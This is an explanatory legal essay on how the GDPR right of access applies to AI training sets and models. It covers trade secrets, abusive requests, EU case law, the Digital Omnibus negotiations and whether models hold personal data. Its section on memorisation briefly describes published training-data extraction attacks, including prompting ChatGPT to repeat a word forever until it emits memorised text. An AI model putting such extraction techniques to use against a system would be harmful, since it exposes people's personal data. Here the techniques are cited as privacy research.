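Under Article 15(4), the right to a copy must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others. Recital 63, part of the explanatory text before the GDPR's articles, mentions trade secrets and intellectual property, in particular copyright in software. It adds that these considerations should not lead a controller to withhold all information. The EDPB counts the controller among the "others", so a developer can rely on its own secrets as well as its partners'.

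The EDPB sets out three steps. The controller must first show that its answer would harm a specific right in the case at hand. A general worry is not enough, and neither is a commercial interest that no legal right protects. The controller must then look for a way to answer without the harm, such as blacking out a name. It may decide which right prevails only if it finds none. For example, a youth welfare office cannot refuse an adult access to their childhood file merely because it also describes parents and social workers, but has to go through the file and remove what it must.

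Odile's request for her own post is an easy case. The post contains information about her landlord, but she wrote it, so sending it back tells her nothing new about him. If the landlord asked for his data, the developer would have to consider Odile's interests, because the post is her data too. Removing her name would protect her little while the post is still online under that name, but it would protect her more if she had deleted the page and the developer's copy was one of the few left.

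Copyright should rarely prevent an answer about a forum post, which usually belongs to the person who wrote it. It might matter if the data about Odile were in a newspaper article. The developer could then send her only the passages about her, which is close to what the CJEU's approach to copies requires.

### Is the composition of a training set a trade secret?

A developer might argue that the list of sites in its corpus, the proportions in which it mixed them and the filters it applied are a trade secret. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, information qualifies if it is not generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A complete recipe for a corpus could well meet all three conditions. It could save a competitor much expensive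 trial and error.

But Odile is asking only for her own post and the address it came from, which would reveal almost nothing to a competitor. The directive protects information that is secret "as a body" or in the precise configuration of its components, so a collection can be secret even if every page in it is public. That doesn't make each page secret.

The EDPB draws a similar distinction in one of its examples. A customer wants the measurements that a medical supply shop took of her legs, and the shop says they would reveal its special measuring technique. The shop may withhold them only if it can prove that they would reveal the technique and that the technique is a trade secret, and it still has to give her everything else. A developer could likewise withhold the design of its filters and still send Odile her text.

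The stronger argument for secrecy is that thousands of people could ask the same developer for their data, compare the answers, and work out many of the sites it had scraped. The EDPB regards a person's reasons for asking as irrelevant, so the developer could not refuse them on that ground alone. But they would learn much less about the proportions and the filters, which are probably more valuable than the names of well-known forums. A developer that relies on a public notice already has to disclose its sources there, so it could hardly treat them as secret when someone asks.

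It is less clear whether secrecy can limit items (a) to (h). In 2023 the EDPB took the view that Article 15(4) applies only to the copy. In 2025 the CJEU allowed trade secrets to be weighed against item (h), so the EDPB's position no longer holds in full. The court has not said whether the same applies to recipients and sources, but its reliance on recital 63, which concerns the right of access as a whole, suggests that it would. According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, Dun & Bradstreet's secrecy argument covered its exact data sources as well as its calculation logic, but the CJEU gave no separate ruling on sources.

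Developers have a much stronger claim to secrecy for the model itself. *How to handle GDPR data access requests in AI-driven personal data processing*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site published before the EU adopted its AI Act, argues that developers should not in principle have to hand over a model, because people could abuse the right of access to obtain commercially sensitive information. It adds that the use of AI does not by itself justify refusing a request. Both points fit the later case law. A developer may well be able to protect its weights, but it would need a separate reason to withhold Odile's post.

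### A model answer to Odile

Suppose Odile sends the developer the address of the forum thread so that it can find her post. The developer relies on legitimate interest and has kept the web address and copying date of every page. It has shared this part of its corpus with a labelling contractor and another AI company in the United States. Its answer could look like this.

| Item | What the developer could tell Odile | What it needs in order to do so |
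|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Yes, it processes data about her | A search of its stored data |
| Copy | Her post as copied and as cleaned, any labels about her, and the replies that mention her | The stored text and labels |
| (a) Purposes | Training and testing its general-purpose language models; the legal basis is legitimate interest | Records of how it used this dataset |
| (b) Categories | Her name, her opinions and her account of a housing dispute; no contact details | The post itself |
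| (c) Recipients | The names of the contractor and the other AI company | A record of who received which part of the corpus |
| (d) Storage | A deletion date, or a fixed period and the event that starts it | A retention rule for training data |
| (e) Rights | How to object, and how to seek correction, erasure or restriction | Standard text, adapted to her case |
| (f) Complaint | She can complain to the CNIL | Standard text |
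| (g) Source | The page's address and the date of copying | The address and date stored with the text |
| (h) Automated decisions | None | Knowledge of how it uses the data |
| Article 15(2): transfers | The safeguards for the copy in the United States | Its transfer agreements |

Any developer should be able to provide items (e), (f) and (h) without looking at the post. Items (a) and (d) depend on decisions it should have made before scraping. The copy and item (b) are easy to provide once it has found the post. Items (c) and (g) are the most likely to be missing, because a developer that did not record where each page came from and where it went cannot easily reconstruct this years later.

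If the developer obtained her post in a ready-made dataset, it should name the supplier under item (g). A general list of suppliers would not be enough if the developer knows which one provided the post. In a comparable EDPB example, a company's privacy notice lists three credit agencies it may consult, but the company must tell a customer who asks which of them it actually used.

*The right of access to large language models* (2024), by the law firm VISCHER, lists disclosure of a person's training data, or at least of its sources, as one way to answer a request about a model. VISCHER warns that people may wrongly conclude that the model itself contains everything in its training set. A careful developer would also add a sentence to its answer to prevent this misunderstanding, and could name the models it trained on the post. Odile would then know which products to check for her own words.

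## When a request may be refused

Odile may only want to know what happened to her forum post, or she may want evidence for a lawsuit or material for an article. She may also be one of thousands of people hoping to put pressure on the developer. Some companies have argued that a request made for the wrong reasons is "excessive" under Article 12(5) of the GDPR, which would let them refuse it or charge a reasonable fee.

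The argument matters for AI training because a single answer gives one person information about only a few texts among billions. People who want to find out how a developer generally obtains its data have to pool many answers or use one in court, and they nearly always have a motive beyond checking their own data.

### A patient and a dentist

A German patient, DW, suspected that a dentist, FT, had made mistakes, and asked for a free copy of the medical records to see whether there were grounds for a claim. FT wanted DW to pay for it, as German law allowed. The dispute reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which asked the CJEU whether a patient could rely on Article 15 for a purpose unrelated to data protection.

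In *Case C‑307/22* (2023), usually called FT v DW, the CJEU ruled for a patient, DW, who wanted access to personal data to check some dental work. Recital 63 gave some basis for refusing, because it describes access as a way for people to be aware of the processing of their data and verify that it is lawful. Fannin and Garrett (2023), two Irish lawyers, explain that the court refused to attach conditions to the right of access that the EU legislature had not expressly laid down. People therefore do not have to give reasons for a request, and they can make one for a legitimate purpose unrelated to data protection. The CJEU added that a controller can charge a person only if they have already received a free first copy.

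An author considering suing an AI developer could therefore ask it for the passages about her in its training set and say openly that her lawyer wants to see them. The answer might establish that the developer copied a particular page, which is often the hardest thing to prove from outside the company.

### The optician's newsletter

In the second case, TC, a man in Austria, subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in the German town of Arnsberg. Thirteen days later he sent the company an access request, according to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026). The company refused, citing reports that TC had subscribed to other businesses' newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation. TC sought damages for the refusal.

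This was TC's first request to the optician, and on 19 March 2026 the CJEU ruled that even a first request can be excessive. Article 12(5) gives repetitive requests as its only example of excessive ones, but the words "in particular" before the example leave room for others. Inside Privacy's *EU Court Defines Limits to the GDPR Right of Access* explains that a single request can be excessive because of its nature, and that the number of requests can also make them excessive.

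The controller has to prove the abuse, and the test is demanding. According to the law firm Heuking's *ECJ* (2026), the controller must show that the person made a formally valid request solely to artificially create the conditions for a damages claim, and not to exercise the rights of transparency and control that access serves. A suspicion that the person might sue is not enough. *CJEU*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, adds that a controller can use public information, such as media reports or blog posts about a person's habit of making requests and then claiming damages.

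This is compatible with FT v DW, even though DW and TC both had compensation in mind. DW's possible claim concerned past dental treatment, and the records would help show whether the claim was justified. On the optician's account, TC had no claim until it mishandled his request, and he had subscribed to the newsletter to bring that about. Many purposes, including journalism and research, fall between checking one's own data and manufacturing a claim. Those purposes should be safe because the controller must prove the abusive intention.

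The same judgment helps people whose requests are genuine. Article 82 of the GDPR gives a right to compensation for damage, but lawyers disagreed about whether this covered a refusal to answer, since refusing access is not itself a use of someone's data. The CJEU decided that it can, as the Austrian law firm E+H notes in *Access, Abuse, Damages*. The person must still prove actual damage, because the court ruled in 2023 that a breach alone does not entitle anyone to compensation. If a developer ignored 10,000 requests and courts awarded each person €100, it would owe €1 million. That is much less than the possible fines, but people could claim it without waiting for a regulator to act.

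Mondaq's *DSAR abuse after Brillen Rottler* argues that the judgment may help controllers little in practice, although many organisations report a rise in tactical requests. Few people leave a public trail as clear as the one the optician described.

### Three requests to an AI developer

Suppose Odile writes to a developer because she is worried about her old post, and says she will complain to the CNIL and claim damages if the company has broken the law. The developer has to answer. Her warning concerns a breach that may already have happened, and checking for one is the purpose recital 63 describes. The closest equivalent to TC would be a man who posts his name on forums he knows developers scrape, sends each developer a request, and demands money from any that reply late.

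A journalist might send requests to six developers and plan to publish a comparison of their answers. FT v DW protects her because reporting is a legitimate purpose, and she does not have to state her purpose anyway. The limits on what she can obtain are a bigger problem. She may learn that a developer copied her newspaper's website and passed the copy to a contractor, but to find out what else is in the corpus, she would need other people to send requests too. The same is true for a researcher.

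In the third case, 10,000 people send a developer the same template in one week. At half an hour each, answering them would take 5,000 hours, or about a year's work for three employees. The developer would surely call the requests excessive, but Article 12(5) refers to requests from one data subject, and each of these people has asked once. In January 2025 the CJEU ruled on the case of a man who had filed 77 complaints with the Austrian regulator in about 20 months. It held that the number of complaints alone did not make them excessive, and that the regulator would have to show he had an abusive intention. It would be odd to treat 10,000 people who each asked once less favourably than him.

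A shared template shows that someone organised the requests, but organising requests is not in itself abusive. The developer would have a better case for refusing if the template offered to withdraw the request in return for money, because such an offer is a sign of an excessive request under the EDPB's guidelines on access. It would also have a better case if the organiser had told people that the aim was to bring the company to a halt. Even then, the developer would have to consider whether each sender shared that aim, since some of the 10,000 might only have wanted a convenient form.

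The developer has some ways to make the work manageable. The EDPB accepts that a sudden wave of requests, for instance after publicity about a company, can justify taking the two extra months. Recital 63 also allows a controller that holds a lot of data to ask people to specify what they are looking for. People who had sent only their names would then have to supply web addresses or usernames, and many would probably give up.

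### What the Uber and Ola drivers obtained

A group of drivers has already tried something like the third request on a smaller scale. Uber and Ola, which use apps to assign passengers to drivers, both ran the relevant business through Dutch companies. Drivers in Britain from the App Drivers and Couriers Union, together with Worker Info Exchange, which helps workers obtain their data, asked the companies for their records and then sued in Amsterdam. *Data Subject Rights as a Tool for Platform Worker Resistance*, a chapter by scholars of information law, treats the litigation as a prime example of workers using data rights to challenge an imbalance of power.

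The drivers were open about their other purposes. Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* describes a plan for a data trust, where drivers could pool the records they received. Uber argued that they were abusing the right of access. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court rejected the argument, because a driver who also wants evidence about employment status can still have a genuine interest in the data. But it let Uber blur the start and end points of trips to protect passengers. The drivers' organisations complained that the court had also made drivers prove they were subject to automated decisions before they could demand an explanation.

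The Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave the drivers much more in three rulings on 4 April 2023, which WageIndicator summarises in *April 2023*. The first concerned how Uber matched drivers with passengers, set prices in advance and calculated average ratings. The second concerned drivers whom Uber had shut out of their accounts for alleged fraud. In the third, Ola drivers wanted to see, among other things, their "fraud probability score" and earnings profile. The court recognised the drivers' right to their data and to meaningful information about the logic of the automated systems, as the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law explains in *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court's Uber & Ola rulings*.

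The court also refused to let the companies withhold relevant information about algorithmic decisions as a trade secret, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber did not fully comply in the case of two dismissed drivers, from Portugal and the United Kingdom. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

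People whose posts are in a training set could copy the drivers' method, but from a weaker position. The drivers had accounts, a union and a clear grievance, and much of what they won concerned automated decisions about them, which training does not normally involve. People like Odile do not know who else is in the training set. A writers' association or a forum's members could organise more easily, since they would know where their texts had appeared and could compare what different developers admitted to holding.

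### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a purpose test to Article 12(5). An access request could be excessive if the person abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The proposal would also lower the standard of proof, so that a controller would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request was excessive. Under an explanatory recital, overly broad and undifferentiated requests would also count as excessive.

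The Commission drafted this wording four months before the CJEU ruled on the optician's newsletter. Its recital gives the example of a person who provokes a refusal to demand compensation. The ruling now covers that case, so the new wording would matter most for other people. A company could argue that DW, the journalist and the drivers all had purposes other than protecting their data. They could reply that the text still requires abuse, and that having another purpose is not abuse, but the company would have a lower burden of proof. The recital on undifferentiated requests would put the 10,000 people with a template at risk of refusal.

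A second change concerns people who supply their data directly. Under the Commission's Article 13, a controller could skip most of the notice to them if it has a clear and limited relationship with the person, its activity is "not data-intensive", and the person can be assumed to know who it is and why it wants the data. This exemption would not apply if the controller passes the data on, sends it outside the EU, makes automated decisions about people or creates a high risk. It would suit a plumber with a customer list, but should not help a forum operator that trains a language model on its members' posts, because that activity is plainly data-intensive.

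The operator might have a better chance with a separate exception for scientific research, which would bring the disproportionate-effort test into Article 13. The Commission paired it with a broad definition of research that allowed commercial aims. The Council's first compromise draft dropped that definition, as the civil-society network European Digital Rights noted in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft from May 2026 ruled out the lighter notice in employment and in dealings with public bodies, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

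The most disputed change is a new Article 88c, which would let developers rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. In the Commission's version, people's interests could still override the developer's. The developer would also have to minimise the data, offer "enhanced transparency" and give people an unconditional right to object. The last two requirements would have improved Odile's position. Her ordinary right to object, under Article 21, depends on her particular situation, and the controller can override it on compelling grounds.

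In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion. Agence Europe (2026) reported that they favoured Article 88c if the legislators added safeguards. They opposed another part of the package, which would have changed the definition of personal data. The supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reports. A narrower definition would reduce the right to know even if Articles 13 to 15 stayed the same, because a company that holds no personal data on someone does not have to give that person a notice or a copy.

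### How the member states reached their position

The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, changed its position on AI training. Its draft of 15 April 2026 rejected Article 88c outright, according to Agence Europe. Denmark objected that little real simplification would remain for AI (Council of the EU, *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text*, 2026). At the end of June, a group of states led by Germany asked for more time, and the Council took the item off its agenda, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by the Czech technology association AAVIT.

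The Council's mandate, agreed on 21 October 2026 (ST 14756/26), included the provision again, as Article 88bis. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises it as allowing developers to rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when they develop or operate an AI system or model. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 would apply to all processing for AI, whatever its legal basis. The ordinary right to object therefore seems to have replaced the Commission's unconditional one.

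The Council also added a rule for sensitive data, such as information about health. A training set may contain it only incidentally. A developer that finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. An access request could lead the developer to such data. If Odile had mentioned an illness in her post, her request would alert the developer to text it then had to remove.

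Another addition, Article 25a, could have a larger effect on the right to know. The Council kept the definition of personal data, but pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, would not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind it. Suppose the forum's operator sells pseudonymised posts to a developer. If the developer could not work out who wrote them, it could tell Odile that it holds no personal data about her, and it would not have to notify her either. Free text often reveals who wrote it, so the developer might be wrong, but she would struggle to prove that without seeing the text.

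Cornelißen reports that the Council wants to make it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests, and that its press release leaves open how far this goes.

Sources disagree about Germany's role in the decision. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, writes that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate. The privacy organisation noyb, in *AI* (2026), says that the Council approved the AI provision with Germany's support. Duffy (2026), in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, also says that Germany and Ireland backed the technology companies' campaign.

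These accounts are consistent if Germany favoured looser rules for AI but voted against the package as a whole. Germany's objections, as Rudl and Cornelißen report them, concern cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, not AI training. Austria's conduct fits the same pattern, since it had rejected the compromise two weeks earlier and demanded more ambition, according to APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (2026). Rudl's account of the vote is more specific, and a vote against the mandate is not evidence that Germany wanted stricter data protection.

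### Supporters and critics

Supporters mostly want certainty, because developers already rely on legitimate interest but a regulator or court in any member state may disagree with them about a particular model. The industry group EAIF (2026) welcomed Article 88c as a clarification. White reports that Irish ministers, whose government chaired the Council's negotiations in October, expect the package to reduce compliance costs and help European businesses compete. Some companies wanted the Council to go further. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, Sweden's business confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, called the Council's weakening of the proposal a step in entirely the wrong direction. Supporters of a stricter rule on requests can add that bad-faith requests take up time that companies could spend on genuine ones.

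Critics object that the package would give up rights for very little simplification. noyb argues that Article 88bis would make AI companies' commercial interests generally prevail, even over people who have never been their customers, and that the largest American firms would benefit most because they hold the most data. It adds that the safeguards the Council mentions already apply. In March, in the Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026), Latvia warned that special rules for AI threaten the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. A European Trade Union Institute study of the effects at work concludes that the Commission's proposal weakens employees' data rights, according to Turki's November 2026 article in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* series.

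Much of the dispute over AI training is about whether the new article settles the balance between the developer's interests and people's rights in advance. noyb thinks it does. Cornelißen thinks the balancing test still applies, because it is part of Article 6(1)(f), to which the new article refers. His reading is more natural on the wording he describes. But if the test still applies unchanged, supporters gain less certainty than they hoped for, and developers would benefit mainly by being able to tell a court that the legislature regards AI training as a legitimate aim.

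The case for changing the rule on requests is weaker. The CJEU has already given controllers a defence against people who manufacture claims, and a test based on purpose would mainly affect those who use access to investigate or sue. If companies need more protection against tactical requests, legislators could copy the court's test into Article 12(5) and leave out the reference to other purposes.

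The European Parliament still has to agree on its position before negotiations can start. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found that its political camps were far apart in October, and Rudl expects a position in February 2027. Parliament could still ask for the enhanced transparency and the unconditional right to object that the Commission first proposed.

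## Finding one person in a training set or a model

When Odile asks a developer about her forum post, the developer can search its stored corpus and test whether the trained model contains anything about her. The results can differ because the post may be in the corpus although the model retained nothing recognisable from it, or the developer may have deleted the corpus while the model can still reproduce one of her sentences. "We hold no data about you" therefore means little until she knows where the developer looked. The CNIL, in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), recommends that developers tell the person making a request whether they understood it to be about the training data or the model.

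### When a developer may say it cannot identify someone

Article 11 of the GDPR, which spares a developer from collecting extra data just to notify people, also affects the requests people make about their data. It covers controllers that do not need to know whose data they hold. If such a controller can show that it cannot identify the person making a request, it must tell them so where possible. The rights in Articles 15 to 20, which include access, correction and erasure, then do not apply unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible.

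Most developers have no need to identify anyone, because a model learns the same thing from Odile's post whether or not the developer knows who she is. The CNIL expects Article 11 to apply often to training sets. But Article 11 doesn't make the data anonymous, so the developer still needs a legal basis for using the post and must protect the data and publish the information that Article 14 requires. It must also demonstrate that it cannot identify her, so a form letter about the size of the corpus would hardly be enough.

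People can supply the missing information in any form, such as an image or a username they have used online. The developer may ask people to prove that the data is theirs only if it has reasonable doubts, and may use what they send only to handle the request. The CNIL recommends that developers explain in advance what information would help, for instance when several people have the same name. A good reply to Odile would therefore ask her for the address of the page.

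Article 11 is in tension with the EDPB's view that there is no general limit on the effort required to answer an access request. One way to reconcile them is to require a developer to search text it already holds, even if the search is slow, but not to create new identifying information, such as a directory of everyone in its corpus. The CNIL is more lenient, especially about models, and accepts that a developer can take disproportionate complexity and cost into account. The CJEU has not decided how far either view applies to training data.

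### What a search of the corpus can find

A developer can search stored text for a string of characters, but it has to know which string to look for, so the result depends heavily on what Odile sends.

| What Odile supplies | What a search can find | What it can miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Her full name | Pages that contain the name | Namesakes; misspellings; replies that call her "she" |
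| Her e-mail address | Pages that print the address | Her forum post, if the forum never displayed the address |
| A username | Posts signed with it | Strangers who use the same name on other sites |
| The page's web address | The stored copy of that page | Copies on other sites; the page itself, if the developer did not keep the address |
| A sentence she wrote | Every exact copy of the sentence | Versions that the developer altered during cleaning; other people's posts about her |

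Shared names make it harder to find one person's data. If a requester's name appears on 300 pages and only four are about her, sending her all 300 would disclose other people's data, while sending nothing would deny her the four. She could add that she lived in Lyon and had a dispute with a landlord, which might narrow the 300 to a few that someone can read. Searching by name alone is easier when the name is rare, and may fail when the person shares a name with a footballer.

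The CNIL suggests a method for large scraped corpora, where keyword searches are difficult. The developer keeps an index of the web addresses it scraped, like the one Common Crawl provides for its public archive, and asks the person making the request for the addresses of the pages concerned. The CNIL does not consider the index compulsory, because the GDPR does not require a developer to retain every address. The method would work well for Odile, but her landlord could use it only if he already knew that the page existed.

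One request shows what happens without an index. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes a person who wrote to OpenAI on 17 June 2023 and later complained to the Dutch authority. The person wanted, among other things, a copy of all their personal data used to train any model and the names of the third parties that had supplied it. The complaint reached the Irish authority in April 2024. In October, OpenAI gave a fuller answer, which included a copy of the personal data it held, a description of its retention policy and a statement that it used information publicly available on the internet. The person replied the next day that their data was still not easily accessible.

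In November OpenAI said that its training data is unstructured and that no index links it to particular people. It could search for a verified identifier, such as an e-mail address, but this would not find everything about a person. It had searched for the requester's verified address and found no instances. It also promised to filter the requester's verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

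The search was a reasonable start, but its result is weak evidence of whether the person's data was in the corpus, since most pages that mention someone do not print their e-mail address. The record contains no mention of an invitation to send web addresses or passages of text, which might have allowed a better search. The Data Protection Commission did not rule on whether OpenAI had done enough. It asked the person to object if they were dissatisfied, heard nothing, and treated the complaint as amicably resolved. It completed its record on 9 May 2025, almost 23 months after the original request.

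### If removing names makes requests unanswerable

A developer that strips names and addresses from its corpus finds it harder to answer people's requests, as well as to notify them. Veale, Binns and Ausloos raised this objection in *When data protection by design and data subject rights clash* (2018), before it became a problem for language models. They argued that an organisation can remove enough identifiers to refuse access requests even though someone else could, with effort, still identify people in the data, which leaves those people at risk without control over their data.

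Odile's post fits that description. If a developer deletes her signature but leaves her account of the quarrel, anyone can paste a distinctive sentence into a search engine and find the original page with her name on it. The developer might tell her that it cannot find her data, even though a neighbour with a copy of the corpus could find it.

The CNIL mostly defends the removal of identifiers. In its example, an organisation that blurs faces it does not need in a set of photographs does not have to keep the originals so that people can later find themselves. Keeping them would expose everyone in the set for the benefit of the few who ask. The CNIL says those few can supply the information the developer lacks. Odile could send the sentence, and the developer could search for it without storing her name.

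That answer works only for people who know what to send. A man whose face the organisation has blurred may have no usable clue left, and Odile's landlord does not know what she wrote about him. The objection is strongest where a developer removes the names and also discards the web addresses, because the addresses are the easiest way to find a page. Keeping them in a separate index, with access limited to staff who answer requests, would preserve much of the right without creating a directory of people. This carries some risk, since each address can lead back to a name while the page is online, although the text itself can often do that too.

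The CNIL does not require the index, but it expects developers to document their sources well enough to respect people's rights. For free text scraped from public pages, the case for keeping the pages' addresses seems stronger than the case for discarding them. The case for keeping them is weaker for photographs or medical records, where a link back to the source could reveal far more than the stored copy does.

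### The argument that a model stores no personal data

Finding the post in a corpus is mainly a search problem, but whether the model contains it is partly a legal dispute. *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, published by Hamburg's data-protection authority (HmbBfDI) in July 2024, takes the most developer-friendly position, concluding that a large language model stores no personal data. On this view, Odile has rights over the training set and over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the underlying model.

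The argument starts with tokens, the numbered pieces of words on which a model trains. The name "Mia Müller", for example, becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which is about anyone. During training, the model's parameters come to represent how tokens relate, such as how often "ller" follows "Mü" in a given context. The HmbBfDI maintains that training does not preserve the original sentences and that the model composes each output afresh.

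The HmbBfDI then compares tokens with the data in earlier CJEU cases, including IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, each of which pointed to a particular person or to something belonging to one. In its view, fragments of words and the statistical relations between them fail the requirement that personal data "relates" to someone, because they do not point to anyone in this way.

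Researchers have made models reproduce training data. The HmbBfDI responds that a model may produce a matching text by coincidence. It adds that deliberately extracting training data takes expertise, money and access to the original data for comparison, so such an attack may involve disproportionate effort or break the law. Under CJEU case law, the possibility of identification counts only if someone is reasonably likely to use the means required.

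The point about fragments would also rule out ordinary files. No single byte in a file containing Odile's post is about her, yet the file is plainly personal data because a computer can put the bytes back in order. The HmbBfDI can fairly reply that no key restores the whole training set from a model as a computer restores a file. But a model can contain some of the training set even if it can't return all of it. The HmbBfDI's argument therefore depends on how much text people can extract, and how easily.

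### How much models memorise

In the best-known early test, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-2 generate 600,000 pieces of text. They used statistical measures to pick 1,800 that looked memorised, then confirmed 604 of them through web searches and with OpenAI's help. Of these, 46 contained people's names in text other than news reports, and 32 contained contact details. Some of the memorised text came from a single document in the training set, so a model could memorise text from someone who posted only once on one forum.

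Two years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They told it to repeat a word forever, and it sometimes stopped after a while and produced other text. They compared this output with a large collection of web pages and found more than 10,000 distinct passages of memorised training data, some containing personal details, for about $200. The researchers did not have OpenAI's training set, so the HmbBfDI overstated how much access an attacker needs. Odile would need even less access, because she knows what she wrote.

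A newer experiment measured memorisation without having a model generate the text. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that each model would continue with exactly the next 50. For about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a probability of at least one half. That requires an average probability of about 98.6% per token, since 0.986 to the power of 50 is roughly one half. At an average of 50% per token, the chance of reproducing the passage would be about one in a quadrillion, so coincidence is not a plausible explanation for the model's results.

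The same model had memorised only about 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel. The web contains many copies and quotations of Harry Potter, and repetition makes memorisation more likely. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) reports earlier estimates that language models can memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training data word for word. These percentages describe whole training sets, not the odds that a model has memorised a particular post. Odile's post is probably closer to *Sandman Slim* than to Harry Potter, though the GPT-2 experiment shows that a single appearance can be enough for memorisation.

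A model can also retain information from a text without retaining its exact wording. Its output might include the fact that Odile once had a dispute with her landlord without repeating a sentence of her post. Tests for exact wording would miss this, though it would often be more harmful than exact copying.

### The argument that memorisation makes a model personal data

Nolte and colleagues, law and machine-learning researchers at the University of Tübingen, argue that a model is itself personal data if it has memorised personal data that someone is reasonably likely to be able to extract. Storing, sharing or fine-tuning the model then counts as processing, and people have rights over what it contains.

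They give four replies to the view that Hamburg adopted. The GDPR covers information in any format, so it does not matter that humans cannot read the parameters. A user can query a model with a person's name, which is impossible with a printed table of statistics (Denmark's authority had compared models to statistical reports). An answer can be partly wrong and still identify someone, as a blurred photograph can. Finally, they cite their own experiment as evidence that models store facts about people.

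In that experiment, the model GPT-J 6B correctly completed a sentence about the last name of the president of the United States with "Trump". The researchers then used an editing tool called MEMIT to change the model's parameters so that it produced "Macron" instead. Its output for an unrelated prompt about the Eiffel Tower stayed the same. But when the researchers reworded the prompt about the president, the model still produced "Trump".

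The experiment is good evidence that parameters can hold a fact about a named person, and that changing one route to the fact can leave others intact. It does not show that a model holds facts about an ordinary forum user, since the president's name must have appeared in the training data a great many times. The opening claim that GPT "probably knows you" goes further than this evidence. The paper's legal conclusion is more careful, because it depends on whether someone could reasonably extract the data.

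Pesch (2025), a law professor in Erlangen, reaches a similar conclusion about publicly available general-purpose models in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*. She considers it highly likely, or even certain, that someone can identify at least some people from such models. Users can obtain training data about some people, she notes, with a question as simple as "Who is …?". She accepts that a model can be anonymous even if an expert could extract something from it, provided that identification is unlikely in practice.

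According to Pesch, two independent sources report that the Hamburg authority expressly gave up its position at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training. That account is second-hand, but the position had also become harder to maintain because Europe's regulators had by then jointly adopted a different one.

### The EDPB's test

Ireland's authority had asked the regulators for a common answer, which they gave in December 2024 in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. They concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that authorities must examine each model separately. Some cases are easy. For example, a model fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice contains personal data because it exists to reproduce something about that person.

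For other models, the EDPB sets two conditions, and a model is anonymous only if it meets both:

- the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant;
- the likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident, is also insignificant.

The test covers every person in the training data and all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model may pass if only the company's employees can access it but fail if the company releases it to the public, because outsiders could then try many more methods.

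The developer must support its claim with evidence. Authorities can look at which sources it excluded, whether it filtered out personal data, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the model. They can also examine its tests against known attacks, although passing them proves only that the model resists those attacks. If the documentation does not show that the measures worked, an authority can find that the developer breached its duty of accountability.

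The test does not show whether the model contains anything about Odile. A model that can recite a politician's biography fails it even if nothing remains of Odile's post. The GDPR then applies to the model, but the developer would still have to find something about her in particular to give her access. In July 2024, the law firm VISCHER took another approach in *Language models with and without personal data*, judging whether a model contains personal data from the perspective of the people who write the prompts and can see the output. The same model could then contain personal data for one user and not for another.

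### Whether the answer depends on who holds the data

The CJEU has since confirmed, in a case that was not about AI, that whether data is personal can depend on who holds it. The judgment, EDPS v SRB, is dated 4 September 2025 (IDPC, *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI*, 2026). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks in the EU, had collected comments from a Spanish bank's former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court accepted that coded data may be personal for the organisation that can trace the codes but not for one that has no reasonable means to do so.

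The SRB still had to tell people that it would pass on their comments, because the duty to inform them arose when it collected the data, and it knew who they were then. If the operator of Odile's forum sells coded posts to a developer, its notice to her therefore has to mention the developer, even if the developer could never identify her.

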